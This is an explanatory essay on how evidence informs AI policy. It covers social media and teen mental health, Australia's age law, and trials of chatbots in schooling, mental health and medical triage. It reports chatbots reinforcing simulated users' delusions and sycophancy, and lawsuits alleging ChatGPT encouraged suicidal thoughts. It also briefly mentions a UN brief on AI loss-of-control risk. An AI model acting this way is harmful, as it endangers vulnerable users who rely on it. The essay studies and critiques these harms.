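A review can't be more current than the studies it covers, and it is usually less current. In 65% of the medical reviews that named a model, the newest model named came from a family with no release since 2023. One answer is a "living" review, which its editors revise whenever new studies appear. The World Health Organization kept a living guideline on COVID-19 drugs during the pandemic, and each new trial added to what doctors knew about the same drug. With language models, editors would also have to decide which old results no longer apply, so the evidence might never accumulate in the same way. Bin Tareaf and colleagues published the software behind their survey so that anyone can rerun it. The software counts and dates papers automatically, but people still have to judge whether the findings are sound.

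The *International AI Safety Report* now publishes updates between its yearly editions. In the foreword to the first Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Bengio wrote that AI was moving too quickly "for a single yearly publication to keep pace". When the full report came out in January 2025, models that reason step by step were new and their implications were uncertain. By October, millions of people used them daily, according to the report's leaders in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The first update, on 15 October, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risks. The second came out on 25 November and covered ways to manage risks, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

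These updates reduce the wait for a summary from a year to a few months. They help most when the evidence itself can be produced quickly, such as tests of what models can do. Studies of effects on people are missing, so there the updates mainly let readers learn of the gap sooner.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI worked faster still when it released a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 September 2026, about two months after the event. The General Assembly had created the panel in August 2025, and the panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report that July. The panel's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), reports the finding that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control,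 but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced its brief in an impressive two months, but it was assessing a single event that OpenAI and outside investigators had already documented. It could not have assessed the symptom chatbot's effects so quickly, because no comparable record exists. The panel published an unedited version of the brief, and its 40 members did not need the UN's approval. Bengio co-chairs the panel and also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so agreement between the panel and the report is not fully independent confirmation. The panel's next annual report is due to inform a meeting of governments in May 2027.

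### Should AI researchers copy the climate panel?

Rishi Bommasani, who led the 2024 statement on evidence-based policy, thinks AI policy needs scientific consensus as well as summaries of the evidence. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) distinguishes producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus, meaning general agreement among experts based on evidence accumulated over time. He considers the *International AI Safety Report* the best synthesis available but found no established process for forming a consensus. He proposes that NeurIPS, the AI conference, take this on because it attracts more than 16,000 people from many branches of the field.

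His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors from a range of disciplines and countries. The authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument rather than by vote. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. This process gives governments a reason to accept the result. IPCC reports have shaped the main climate treaties.

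The procedure is also slow. The IPCC publishes a full assessment about every five years, long enough for seven to ten generations of language models. This pace works for climate science because the physics of the atmosphere stays the same between reports. A consensus about what language models can do would probably be out of date before governments had finished editing the summary.

Bommasani's own examples partly avoid this problem. He wants researchers to agree on which evaluations are trustworthy and how to choose the thresholds that decide which models a law covers. Agreement on how to test a model should last longer than agreement on the results. It would also help in applying the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models with state-of-the-art methods, because experts disagree about what those methods are.

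Bommasani expects people to object that policy is not the business of a scientific conference and that AI researchers disagree too much. He answers that NeurIPS has often widened its scope, and that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first. People who disagree about the risks can still agree on how to measure them. Industry influence is a more serious problem, because NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from AI companies and many of their employees attend. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, but they would have to be much stricter than the ones for reviewing papers, since a consensus on thresholds could determine which companies a law regulates.

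Bommasani wrote the proposal before the United Nations formed its panel, which now does some of this work. The UN panel can publish faster than the IPCC because it doesn't need governments to approve its findings, but this also gives governments less reason to feel bound by them. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority unless they balance political legitimacy and scientific independence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which another group of experts updates about once a year, covers what to study rather than what governments should do.

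Consensus can also distort evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains that the panel's agreed definition of AI leaves out the people who develop it, although its report elsewhere identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of some harms. Bommasani acknowledges a related criticism of the IPCC, that authors seeking agreement concentrate on expected outcomes and neglect extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus text might cover those least. Bommasani also proposes surveying researchers at NeurIPS before and after a public debate. This would take days instead of years, and the organisers could publish the whole range of opinion without needing agreement.

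## Whether more studies settle a dispute: social media and young people

Faster research on chatbots would help governments only if the results brought people closer to agreement. The closest test of this is the dispute over social media and teenagers. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) found more than 1.5 million publications about social media since 2020 in Google Scholar. Yet *Australia's Social Media Ban for Teens May Not Be the Best Solution* (Smithsonian Magazine, 2026) still described the evidence of harm to most adolescents' mental health as inconclusive after two decades of research.

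### Haidt and Rausch's seven lines of evidence

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch set out the case against social media in a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026). They argue that the platforms are not reasonably safe for adolescents. They also think the spread of social media in the early 2010s probably helped cause the rise in teenage depression, anxiety and self-harm that followed in many Western countries, but they consider this claim harder to establish than the first.

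Three of their seven lines of evidence are testimony from young people, from the adults around them, and from inside the companies. In one poll, 62% of American parents wished TikTok had never been invented. A Snap employee counted about 10,000 user reports a month of sextortion, in which blackmailers threaten to publish sexual images. Testimony is good evidence of sextortion, because the victims know what happened to them, but much weaker evidence about depression, because a parent who watches a child become unhappy cannot tell whether the phone was the cause.

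The other four lines are types of academic study:

| Type of study | A finding Haidt and Rausch cite | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys at one point in time | Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, depression was about twice as common in those using social media for at least five hours a day as in those using it for under an hour | Unhappy teenagers may use social media more |
| Surveys that follow the same people | Among 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy use predicted more symptoms of anxiety and depression later | Something else, such as trouble at home, may cause both |
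| Randomised trials of cutting down | In 32 trials with 5,544 participants, depression fell by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28 | Most trials lasted a week or two, and participants knew which group they were in |
| Natural experiments | Mental health worsened in parts of Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States after fast internet arrived | Fast internet changes more than social media use |

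Haidt and Rausch found one natural experiment with the opposite result. Wellbeing in the United States improved where broadband arrived between 2000 and 2008, which the study's researchers attributed mainly to better local economies. If broadband can improve mental health through jobs, it can also damage it through something other than social media, such as gaming. A study of Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges from 2004 to 2006 largely avoids this problem and found that symptoms of mental illness increased. However, it covers only college students, who were using a much simpler website than today's apps.

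### The sceptics' figures and what they mean

Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, and Amy Orben reported in 2019 that digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing, which they considered too little to justify a change in policy. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in *Nature* that an association over time, where studies find one, suggests that troubled young people use social media more or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cites do not support this, though they accept that some research finds effects in both directions. The psychologist Chris Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found that cutting down on social media had an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197, which includes zero.

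Haidt and Rausch object that such averages combine different things. Jeff Hancock and colleagues at Stanford combined 226 studies and found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and overall wellbeing, but 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. When other researchers divided Ferguson's experiments by length, those under a week made mental health worse by 0.175 standard deviations and longer ones improved it by 0.156. The objection is fair, but dividing results after seeing them can also mislead, since some subgroup will often show an effect by chance. A new trial designed to test effects over a week or longer would be more convincing than another reanalysis.

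Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the same numbers. Suppose a quarter of teenagers are heavy users, and 20% of them are depressed, compared with 10% of the others. Heavy users have double the risk, which sounds alarming. But the correlation between heavy use and depression is 0.13, so heavy use explains less than 2% of the variation in depression, and described that way the link sounds trivial.

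A small average effect can also make a large difference among the people who are worst off. Haidt and Rausch use a wellbeing scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 indicates probable depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people fall below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations, the average wellbeing benefit in the 32 trials, would cut that share by about a third, to 5.0%. Even Ferguson's estimate of 0.088 would reduce it to 6.5%. But the calculation assumes that the most depressed people benefit as much as everyone else. It also assumes that the benefit lasts, which trials of a week or two cannot show.

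### Why a trial that finds nothing does not show safety

Bak-Coleman and colleagues, including Orben and Narayanan, argue that ordinary randomised trials are badly suited to measuring what social media does to a society. Almost everyone already uses it, so researchers usually ask people to stop and see what changes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to asking long-time users of the language-learning app Duolingo to take a week off. The users would forget very little, but that would not mean the app had taught them nothing. In an experiment on X, switching to the platform's algorithmic feed changed people's political views, but switching away from it did not change them back.

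A short trial can even show the opposite of the long-term effect. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, while the health benefits take much longer to appear. Withdrawal might likewise explain why people felt worse in the shortest experiments on reducing social media use.

Trials of individuals also miss effects that pass between people. In a trial during an American election, Facebook showed some users which of their friends had voted. This produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 among the users' friends, so a study that counted only the direct effect would have missed most of the extra votes. In a mental health trial, a teenager who quits social media alone may lose touch with friends who stay. Haidt and Rausch cite a 2023 study in which college students wanted to be paid to quit alone but would have paid to have most other students quit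 too.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect these problems to push most estimates towards zero, though they accept that some trials could exaggerate an effect. A trial that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that social media is safe. It isn't evidence of harm either, and someone already convinced of harm could use the same reasoning to dismiss every unwelcome result. The best protection against that is a trial that both sides would take seriously even if it found no effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend longer trials that assign whole groups of connected people, and point to research on teenagers that already uses this design. They also recommend comparing methods with different weaknesses, which is close to Hill's viewpoint of consistency.

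### Poor data and selective reviews

Most studies ask teenagers to estimate how long they spend on social media. Random mistakes in these estimates make a real association with depression look weaker, but if depressed teenagers tend to overestimate their use, the association will look stronger than it is. The companies have exact records, but researchers depend on the companies for access. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts (Belli, 2026, *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*).

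Companies also run their own trials. In 2020 Meta asked a random group of users to leave Facebook for a week, and they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the work and dismissed the result as biased by negative media coverage. A lawsuit made this public in November 2025. Meta's objection may have some merit, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. But the objection applies equally to the academic trials, and Meta could have published it along with the result.

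Expert reviews have not resolved the dispute. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports relied on similar types of research but shared less than 1% of their sources, and they reached different conclusions. They also differed in how accurately they cited studies and how openly they acknowledged limitations. When there are thousands of studies, two panels can each assemble a respectable body of evidence with almost no sources in common. Przybylski is a party to the dispute, but anyone can check the overlap in the reports' sources.

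Some official reports also address different questions. The US Surgeon General's office concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine whether social media was sufficiently safe for children. A report from the US National Academies concluded that studies following young people over time could not establish that social media caused harm. Both conclusions can be true, but they place the burden of proof on different sides, and more studies of teenagers cannot determine which side should bear it.

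Research has still narrowed the dispute. Few people now deny that heavy users are more often depressed, and it is clearer that the association varies by place and sex. The World Happiness Report describes a survey of 15-year-olds in 47 countries that compared those who used social media for more than seven hours a day with those who used it for less than one. Among girls in Western Europe, the heavy users rated their lives almost a full point lower out of ten, while among boys outside Western Europe there was essentially no difference. The World Happiness Report concludes that heavy use explains an important part of young people's unhappiness in some countries, but far from all of it. Across the 47 countries, a sense of belonging at school made about six times as much difference as social media use.

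### Australia's minimum age of 16

Governments and courts acted without a consensus. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young user, according to *The Case Against Social Media*, published in Haidt and Rausch's newsletter After Babel. That verdict concerned one person and does not establish the average effect on adolescents. Australia went much further by restricting a whole age group. Since 10 December 2025, it has required ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children face no penalty, and parents cannot grant exceptions. The UK government announced a similar plan in June 2026, before Australia had published its own evaluation.

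That evaluation follows more than 4,000 children and their parents. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, compares the weeks before the law took effect with the situation about three months after:

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
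| Used social media at least daily | about 61% | about 58% |
| Felt they were missing out if they had no account | 43.3% | 36.3% |

About half of the children who kept their accounts said that the platform had not checked their age. Few had used technical tricks to get around the law. eSafety found little change in sleep, sport or time with friends. Among children who used social media, the share whose parents did not know about it rose from one in four to one in three. Holt (2026) reported in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that messaging and gaming increased, but there was no statistically significant change in the use of AI chatbots.

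Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, published in the *BMJ*. They compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over, who should be alike in most respects except that the law applies only to the younger group. They found no detectable difference in social media use among the 408 participants, but they had planned the study to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a gap of 20. The study also has the problem that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, because fifteen- and sixteen-year-olds are often in the same class. If the law changed the habits of the whole class, comparing the two age groups would miss the change.

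BFI's *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a University of Chicago brief on economic research by Sunstein and six others, suggests that the law may lose what effect it has. It estimates that about 27% of Australians aged 14 and 15 comply. On average, teenagers said they would comply if around three-quarters of their peers did. The researchers therefore expect compliance to fall unless enforcement improves. However, teenagers may not do what they say they would, and the regulator's finding that fewer children feel left out suggests the opposite.

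Even basic measurements differ, such as the share of under-16s still using restricted platforms. In surveys from roughly the same months, it was 64% in the economists' sample, 81.5% in the regulator's and over 85% in Barnes and colleagues'. The surveys covered different ages and asked different questions, which may explain much of the gap.

These results show that Australia enforced the law poorly in its first months. They provide almost no evidence on whether using less social media improves mental health, because most children hardly reduced their use. That evidence may come later. eSafety plans to publish findings until 2028, and researchers will link the surveys to school tests and health records, according to Digital Watch's *Australia begins a landmark study on social media minimum age*. But the law began everywhere on the same day, so no part of Australia can serve as a comparison.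 If the government had started in a few states, it could have compared whole communities with and without the restriction, which individual trials cannot do.

### What each side concludes about chatbots

Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, thinks regulators waited too long with social media and are repeating the mistake with chatbots. He points out that outsiders can at least collect public posts from a social network, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. He wants the law to define what is safe and officials to check for it, as they do with food. The argument for outside checks holds even if social media turns out to be fairly harmless, because without them nobody could find out whether chatbots are too.

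Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion in *From social media to artificial intelligence*. They write that weak research led to a "misunderstanding of social media harms", and they expect many studies on AI and young people that could repeat its faults. They want researchers to correct these faults first and to interpret findings in a measured, incremental way. Przybylski, one of these colleagues, also warns in his work with Lloyd-Hurwitz that policies based on poor summaries of evidence may be ineffective or do unintended harm. Australia's experience partly supports this warning, since its law has made little difference so far and more parents are unaware of what their children do online. But better studies of depression would not have made the platforms check users' ages.

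Many people have never used a chatbot for health advice or schoolwork, so researchers can still run trials that introduce one instead of taking it away from habitual users. Social media researchers have mostly lost that option. For the symptom chatbot, assigning individuals would probably be enough, because the advice mainly affects the person who receives it. For homework, assigning whole schools would be better, since teachers may change the work they set once most of a class uses a chatbot. Such trials will become harder to run as more people start using chatbots for these purposes.

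## What studies show about harm from everyday chatbot use

A few research teams have run trials that give some people a chatbot and leave others without one. The best of these trials concern schoolwork and health advice, where researchers can measure a result within hours. Research on mental health relies much more on surveys and individual cases, although the suspected harms there include suicide.

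### Learning and thinking

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment in maths classes with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. They divided the students at random into three groups for practice sessions. One group had GPT Base, a version of GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints without revealing the answer. The third practised without AI. Afterwards everyone took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the third group:

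| Group | Practice problems solved correctly | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

If students who practised alone scored 60 out of 100 on the test, a 17% reduction would mean a score of about 50. *Generative AI can harm learning*, the first version of the paper, suggests that students learned less because they used GPT Base as a "crutch". A school that looked only at the practice results would have concluded that GPT Base helped students a lot.

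This is good evidence that a chatbot can reduce learning, because it comes from a randomised experiment with a real test as the outcome. Unusually, the experiment also tested a remedy, as Orben and Matias recommend. The remedy, GPT Tutor, largely removed the harm, but students who used it did no better on the test than students who had no AI. The main weakness is that the experiment covered one subject, one older model and a short period. Newer models make fewer mistakes in maths, which could help students learn more or tempt them to rely on the chatbot too much.

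The experiment also can't show how many students use chatbots this way at home. A 2026 study of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years gives some indirect evidence. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, the study found that after ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems AI could easily solve and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. The study is observational, and a tutoring program's records would not normally show which students had a chatbot open. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes a June 2026 working paper on the same change in study habits and cautions that no single study settles how much students use AI or how much it harms them.

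The best-known study of AI and thinking provides weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab asked 54 people to write essays using ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o), a search engine or neither, and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. According to the summary in *PAUSE*, the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering them. Some effects persisted when they later wrote without help, which Kosmyna and colleagues called "cognitive debt".

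The evidence for lasting effects comes from only 18 of the 54 participants, those who took part in that last session. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) also criticises the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of transparency. Even if the recordings are sound, less brain activity during a task may only mean that the person did less of the work, so it does not show damage. The finding that people could not recall their own essays is easier to interpret and fits the Turkish results.

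Combining many studies has not produced a reliable answer. In May 2025, a journal from the publisher of *Nature* published a meta-analysis by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan that found ChatGPT helped students learn. According to GovTech, they concluded that governments could introduce policies to promote ChatGPT in education. The journal retracted the article on 22 April 2026, citing discrepancies in the analysis that two outside readers had pointed out. Wang and Fan did not respond to correspondence about the retraction, according to the *Retraction Note*. A government that waited for a peer-reviewed meta-analysis before acting could have relied on this one for almost a year.

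Many of the underlying studies also lacked a fair comparison. Alyssa Lawson and colleagues examined the research behind two favourable meta-analyses, including the retracted one. They found that most of it did not compare ChatGPT with comparable teaching, according to NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado. If one class gets ChatGPT and extra exercises while another gets neither, the first class may do better because of the exercises.

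A May 2026 meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference between studies that used GPT-3.5 and those that used GPT-4. One explanation it offers is that the tasks rarely required more than GPT-3.5 could do. If so, findings about learning may stay relevant longer than scores on capability tests. But poor comparisons in the underlying studies could also have hidden a difference.

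The most recent broad review is *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026). The reviewers considered the evidence on learning and thinking the strongest of any they covered, although only three of their 15 papers on the subject were experiments. They found conflicting results on critical thinking and no studies of long-term effects. So it is well established that students can learn less when a chatbot gives them answers, but it is unknown how often this happens or whether they catch up later.

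### Loneliness, dependence and crisis

In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI published a randomised trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for four weeks. They assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on these measures. But according to Diel and colleagues, the assigned conditions made no significant difference.

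The trial is weaker evidence of harm than its design suggests, because the researchers controlled the kind of chatbot but not how much people used it, and there was no comparison group without a chatbot. The link between heavy use and loneliness is only a correlation, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Another study cited by Diel and colleagues supports that explanation. It surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. A months-long trial that introduced chatbots to new users could show whether chatbot use causes loneliness.

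Estimates of how many people become dependent on chatbots are also unreliable. In one survey of 1,000 users, 76% showed light to moderate dependence. But most researchers adapted their questionnaires from scales for smartphone or internet addiction, or wrote their own, and nobody has checked the scores against clinical diagnoses. Some questionnaires do not distinguish relying on a chatbot for work from being emotionally attached to it.

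OpenAI has much better access to what users write. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of severe distress, such as suicidal thoughts, in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Diel and colleagues point out that the estimate comes from OpenAI's own automated classifiers and that nobody outside the company has verified it. Because such distress is rare, even a small error rate could greatly distort the estimate. If the classifiers wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, 800,000 of the 1.2 million cases would be false.

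Even a perfect count of people in distress who use ChatGPT would not show how many of them it harms. Many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and some of those 1.2 million may have received good advice. The figure is still useful because it shows how many people a mistake in ChatGPT's crisis responses could reach.

Diel and colleagues' review shows how little research goes beyond this. They searched for papers in September and November 2025 and included 119:

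| Subject | Papers | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms in general | 32 | Conceptual articles without new data |
| Chatbots used for mental health support | 29 | Tests with invented patients (18) |
| Relying on chatbots for thinking | 15 | Studies of correlation (5) |
| Emotional dependence and problematic use | 36 | Surveys of correlation at one point in time (19) |
| Delusions linked to chatbots, or "AI psychosis" | 7 | Conceptual articles (6) |

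Tests with invented patients show that chatbots sometimes respond badly to people in crisis. In the only paper on delusions that reported new data, researchers simulated users whose beliefs became steadily stranger. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and more so when the user only hinted at them. These tests cannot show what a real person would have done next. Diel and colleagues found no research on whether sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users, worsens symptoms.

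Diel and colleagues deliberately left research on benefits out of their review, included preprints and did not assess the quality of the papers. They also write that they found no randomised trials, although they describe the 981-person study as one. Their review is a reliable guide to what researchers have studied, but it cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

### What lawsuits and case reports can reveal

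The most serious allegations come from lawsuits against OpenAI, in which several American families claim that ChatGPT encouraged the suicidal thoughts of a relative who later died. Psychiatrists and journalists have also described people whose delusions began or grew worse during long conversations with a chatbot.

Individual cases can reveal a harm that no survey would find. A lawsuit may bring out the full record of a conversation, and if the chatbot discouraged a suicidal person from telling their family, the record proves it. That is enough to establish that the company should fix the problem, even without statistics. The record can also show how the failure developed, for example whether the chatbot began with sound advice and abandoned it after hundreds of messages.

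But like other incident reports, the cases cannot show how often this happens. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users were typical of the world's population and the chatbot had no effect on any of them, about 72,000 would still die by suicide each year, and some would have discussed it with ChatGPT. There could therefore be a few dozen lawsuits whether the chatbot causes many deaths, causes very few, or prevents more than it causes. Many bereaved families also never see the conversations, so some cases may go unreported.

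To estimate how often chatbots harm people in crisis, researchers would need a random sample of those people's conversations and some way to learn what happened to them afterwards. Only the chatbot companies have the conversations. Diel and colleagues found that just two of the 29 papers on mental health support studied exchanges between patients and chatbots.

Companies have introduced remedies without good evidence that they work. OpenAI updated ChatGPT in October 2025 to respond better in sensitive conversations, but Diel and colleagues note that early independent tests still found risks. ChatGPT Health, a version for medical questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026, can display a banner with a crisis helpline. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it with 14 descriptions of people with suicidal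 thoughts, each in 16 variants. Only four of the 14 triggered the banner. For one description, of a man who had thought of a specific method, the banner appeared in all 16 variants. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger he was in, it appeared in none. The study involved no real patients, so it could not show whether people who see the banner call the helpline.

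### Health advice from a chatbot

The Oxford trial mentioned earlier is the closest real counterpart to the imagined trial of the symptom chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, then named the possible conditions and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use. Most people in the last group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

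On their own, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without a chatbot did better at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing what to do. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

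In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation. Only a third of these suggestions were relevant, and users were not good at picking the right one. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words, one reply recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

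The trial found no added danger and no benefit, compared with ordinary searching, in people's decisions about where to seek care. It could easily have missed a small danger, because with 600 responses in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups was nearly six percentage points, far more than the 0.4 points in the imagined example. A panel using GRADE would also lower its rating because the participants were not ill and because of the models' age. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether people using them would do any better. When they replaced the participants with simulated patients, the results were better and had little relation to those of real people.

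Most tests of newer models have not involved users. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases, each in 16 variants, and asked how urgently the patient needed care. In cases where doctors considered emergency care the only right answer, it recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours 52% of the time. That figure comes from only four of the 60 cases, which described two illnesses, and most of the errors concerned a worsening asthma attack. In a separate check with four textbook emergencies, including stroke, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency. It overestimated the urgency in 65% of the cases that needed no medical care, mostly by recommending a routine appointment.

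Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required a single letter as the answer and had not allowed the chatbot to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues varied this:

| How the case was written and answered | Correct in all 60 cases | Urgency underestimated in the four emergencies |
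|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| A patient's own style, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| A patient's own style, free text | 78.7% | 50% |

ChatGPT Health scored 80.0% on the same versions of the 60 cases, so the newer models were only slightly better. The high error rate for free text is partly a result of the scoring. In each of those errors, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, but the scale had no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now". Same-day advice may still be too slow for someone who is struggling to breathe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that a regulator should not base a rule on one percentage from one format, but they do not show that chatbots are safe.

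*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test of advice to doctors. The test uses 100 real questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists, with ten variants of each. Twenty-nine doctors rated how much harm a patient could suffer if a doctor took, or failed to take, each of 4,249 possible actions. By mid-2026, the researchers had updated the study and tested 45 language models and four specialised medical tools.

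Following the advice of the systems in the main comparison could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The specialised tools, which look up medical sources before answering, made the fewest errors. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. Newer models vary, but their advice can differ greatly from that of older ones. In one example, a cancer patient wanted to continue a treatment after a dangerous reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and involving her specialists, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead cautiously.

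Wu and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the doctor did nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model. A model's marginal risk therefore depends on whether the patient could otherwise have seen a specialist. Wu and colleagues warn that their percentages are scores on selected cases, not rates of injury among real patients. Their automated grader was strict, and often marked advice as omitted when a model had implied it but not stated it.

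They also tested remedies. Having one model review another's advice reduced errors if the final reviewer was strong. In a randomised study, 101 American doctors wrote better treatment plans with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but they left out many of its good suggestions and scored below several models working alone. People failed to use good advice in both this study and the Oxford trial, so a more accurate model alone will not solve the problem.

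*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which doctors judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to patients' questions to be unsafe. Studies have shown that chatbots give dangerous health advice and roughly how often they do so in tests, but none counted the people who were harmed by following it.

### Laws on chatbots for children

California legislated before most of this research appeared. In October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that respond like a person and can meet a user's social needs. Its supporters included Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of exchanges with a chatbot on the platform Character.AI. The law took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to:

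- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- maintain and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service;
- remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those children;
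- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they made.

People harmed by a violation can sue. On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared the bill could amount to a complete ban on minors using them.

The evidence supports some parts of SB 243 better than others. A crisis referral is a small burden, so a few well-documented cases are enough to justify it under Hill's reasoning that slight evidence can justify mild measures. The ChatGPT Health results suggest that the law should also require companies to test whether referrals appear when they should, since publishing a procedure does not guarantee that they will. The three-hour reminder is harmless, but none of these studies tested one, and a child who uses a chatbot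 for two hours every night would never see it. The annual count of referrals will show how often the system responded, but not how often it failed to respond or what happened to the child.

By August 2026 there were nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and several federal ones, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose funders include technology companies, published the report. Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides and other tragedies establish a clear need for regulation, but objects that many bills copy failed social media policies. Ambrose advises against age checks for all users, bans for minors, content restrictions, legal time limits and warning labels, and warns that differing state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children.

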